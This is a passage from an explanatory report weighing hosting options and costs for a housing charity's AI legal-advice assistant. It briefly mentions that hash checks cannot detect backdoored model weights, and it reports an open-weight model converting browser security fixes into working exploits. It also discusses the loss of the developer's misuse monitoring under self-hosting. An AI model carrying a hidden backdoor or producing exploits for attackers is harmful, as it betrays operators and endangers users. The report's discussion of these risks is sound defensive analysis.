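If the hashes, signature and template all match, the charity knows that it has the files the named publisher signed. It doesn't know whether the publisher trained the model fairly or whether the weights contain a backdoor. A technician could also load a different model after the check. Recomputing the hash every time the server starts would catch that change, unless the technician also controlled the check.

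### What 1,000 conversations a day would cost

Suppose the charity's traffic grows from 200 conversations a day to 1,000, each with four questions of 300 tokens and four answers of 500. The charity's software adds a system prompt of 1,000 tokens and one page of housing law, which takes 2,500 tokens if it is as long as the average web page in Anthropic's *Pricing*. The software sends everything again with each question, so the four requests contain 3,800, 4,600, 5,400 and 6,200 tokens, or 20,000 in all. The answers contain 2,000. Apart from the page length, these figures are guesses that the charity should replace with averages from its own logs.

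#### The endpoint

In a day, the charity would send 20 million tokens and receive 2 million. In November 2026, Anthropic charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5, its mid-priced model. The daily bill would be

20 × $2 + 2 × $10 = $60

or 6 cents per conversation. The larger Opus 5.5 would cost $120 a day, and the small Haiku 5.5 only $3. Anthropic also gives a discount on text that it has recently processed. If every tenant replied within five minutes, the charity could use this to lower the Sonnet bill to about $37. Long reasoning before each answer would raise it, since providers generally bill reasoning as output.

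#### The rented machine

Microsoft's protected machine has one NVIDIA H100 GPU. CloudPrice's *Standard NCC40ads H100 v5* lists it at $6.98 an hour in one US region and $7.89 in two others. At the lower rate, the charity would pay $167.52 a day, or about $61,000 a year, no matter how few tenants used it. The protection seems to cost nothing extra, because Holori's *Azure standard nc40adsh100 v5 Price* lists the ordinary version at the same hourly rate. Holori also lists a 45% discount on the ordinary version for a three-year commitment. If Microsoft offered the same discount on the protected version, it would cost about $92 a day.

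The charity would leave this machine idle most of the time. If the machine could write 1,000 tokens a second across all its conversations at once, an assumption a technician would have to test, it would finish the day's 2 million output tokens in 33 minutes. That is 2.3% utilization, not counting the time needed to read the questions. At the full hourly price, the rented machine would match Sonnet's cost at about 2,800 conversations a day. It would need about 56,000 to match Haiku's, which is more than it could answer in a day at the assumed speed.

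#### The owned machine

Buying hardware can be much cheaper than renting it, at least before wages. Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown Week 9* (2026), a column for people who run models at home, reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B, compressed to 4 bits, writes 35 tokens a second on an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU. At that speed, one GPU would need almost 16 hours to write the day's answers, a utilization of 66%, again without the time for reading. If a tenth of the conversations arrived in the same hour, they would need 56 tokens a second, so the charity should buy two computers with one GPU each. Software that handles several conversations at once would increase each GPU's output, but a second computer would still be useful when the first one breaks.

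The research institute Epoch AI put the price of the newer RTX 5090 at under $2,500 in August 2025. With another $2,500 for the rest of each computer, the two computers would cost $10,000, or about $9 a day over three years. If they drew 0.8 kilowatts on average at 35 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add $7 a day. A technician who worked on them one day a week at $400 a day would add an average of $57 a day. The total is $73 a day, which is more than the Sonnet bill. Most of it is the technician's wages, and the rented machine would need a technician too.

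The strongest open-weight models need far more memory. Meta released Muse Spark Open on October 15, 2026, and Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters. At 8 bits per weight, it would fill almost nine of the rented H100s, at about $1,500 a day. According to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026), it can also run on four Mac Studio computers that together cost roughly $38,000, or about $35 a day over three years, before electricity and wages. But these computers would have to read about 230 tokens and write 23 every second, and several times more at busy hours. The charity should measure their speed before buying them.

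Whether a three-year purchase saves money also depends on future prices. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, so the endpoint may soon be much cheaper. The charity's computers would keep some of their value, because they could run better small models as developers released them.

### What self-hosting gives up

#### Capability

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its latest overall estimate, from May 29, 2026, Epoch found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The gap was six months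 when Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher outright.

The real gap may be wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and the leading closed companies don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists larger gaps in particular fields, such as six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026, but none of these estimates covers housing advice.

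They also describe models too large for the charity's gaming GPUs. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one such GPU could run models as good as the best from six to 12 months earlier, but cautioned that the practical lag might be longer. Small models are weaker on factual knowledge, which matters for legal questions. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Qwen3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B had caught up with GPT-5 on its overall index. But on a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers, they scored −42 and −45, against −10 for GPT-5. Newer small models, such as Qwen3.8 27B, may do better.

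This weakness is less serious if the charity's software supplies the current law with every question, because the model then works from that text instead of relying on its training. It could still cause trouble when a tenant asks about something the supplied page doesn't cover.

#### Security staff

A developer that runs an endpoint employs people to watch for intruders and install updates at night. If the charity runs the assistant on its own machine, it has to do this itself. An October 2026 report by Epoch AI suggests that it now has less time to install updates than it used to. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Attackers could do the same with fixes for the software on the charity's server.

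One technician working one day a week provides little protection against intruders. An intruder who got into the charity's server could read every stored conversation, including the one about the sublet room. The charity's website and logs are exposed to that risk in all three arrangements, but self-hosting adds more software to keep secure. Renting helps only partly, because the host maintains the physical machine but the charity still maintains the programs on its virtual machine.

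#### The developer's misuse monitoring

The charity also loses the developer's monitoring. If a fraudster used the assistant to write hundreds of fake eviction notices, the developer of a closed model might notice the pattern and alert the charity. If the charity ran the model on its own machine, only the charity would be watching. According to Mint, Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because others can modify open-weight models and deploy them on their own. The charity gets that training with the download, but Meta can't monitor the charity's machine.

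This is probably a small loss for a housing assistant. The charity can limit how many questions each visitor sends and have an adviser review unusual ones. The tenant may prefer this arrangement, since no filter will flag her conversation for the developer's staff to read.

### How the choice depends on the main worry

If the charity worries most about privacy and has competent technical staff, running the assistant on its own machine is a good choice, because it doesn't have to trust a host or developer with the data or rely on their retention terms. Without such staff, the rented protected machine is probably safer, because a professional data center is harder to burgle than an office. The rented machine is also the only option that could hide the tenant's question from the charity itself, if the charity put the whole assistant inside the TEE and gave her a trustworthy way to check the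 attestation report. An endpoint with zero data retention costs less than either at this level of traffic, but the charity has to trust the host's promise not to keep the data.

Where a model runs has little effect on whether its advice favors landlords. The charity should pick the model that does best on its lawyer's matched questions, and endpoints make it cheap to try several. Asking Sonnet all 600 questions would cost less than $8 if each request were as long as the first one in the cost example. The lawyer's 20 hours of marking would cost far more. Open weights add useful evidence if the developer has also published the training data, but few have. The charity should also count each model's total errors, because an even-handed model that is often wrong may harm more tenants than a more accurate one with a slight slant.

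The best reason for the charity to hold the weights itself is that the model behind an endpoint can change without notice. The files on the charity's own machine stay the same until someone replaces them, and checking the hash reveals any replacement. With an endpoint, the charity can only ask for a dated version, if the developer offers one, and keep testing. Even with fixed weights, an update to the serving software can change the answers, so the technician should repeat the housing questions after each update. The charity also has to keep its page on the law current, because fixed weights won't reflect later changes in the law.

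The tenant might rank the options differently. A charity with its own machine can change the model without leaving a trace outside its office. On protected hardware, the charity could enter each new model's hash in a public log, much as Meta does for WhatsApp, and the tenant's software could refuse any model not in the log.

An organization can also combine these arrangements. UC San Diego's *Responsible AI, Privacy and Hosting* describes a gateway that sends some requests to commercial cloud services and others to open-weight models at the university's own supercomputer center, partly according to how sensitive the data is. Requests to the university's own machines never reach the model's developer. The university has approved its chat assistant for student records in suitable services, but not for health records or Social Security numbers. It publishes the decisions behind these rules.

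The charity could similarly send general questions to a closed model and keep pasted notices on its own machine. It would then have to maintain and test two systems, and a mistake in the sorting software could send a notice to the wrong one. The tenant's only evidence of where her notice went would be a label on the charity's page.
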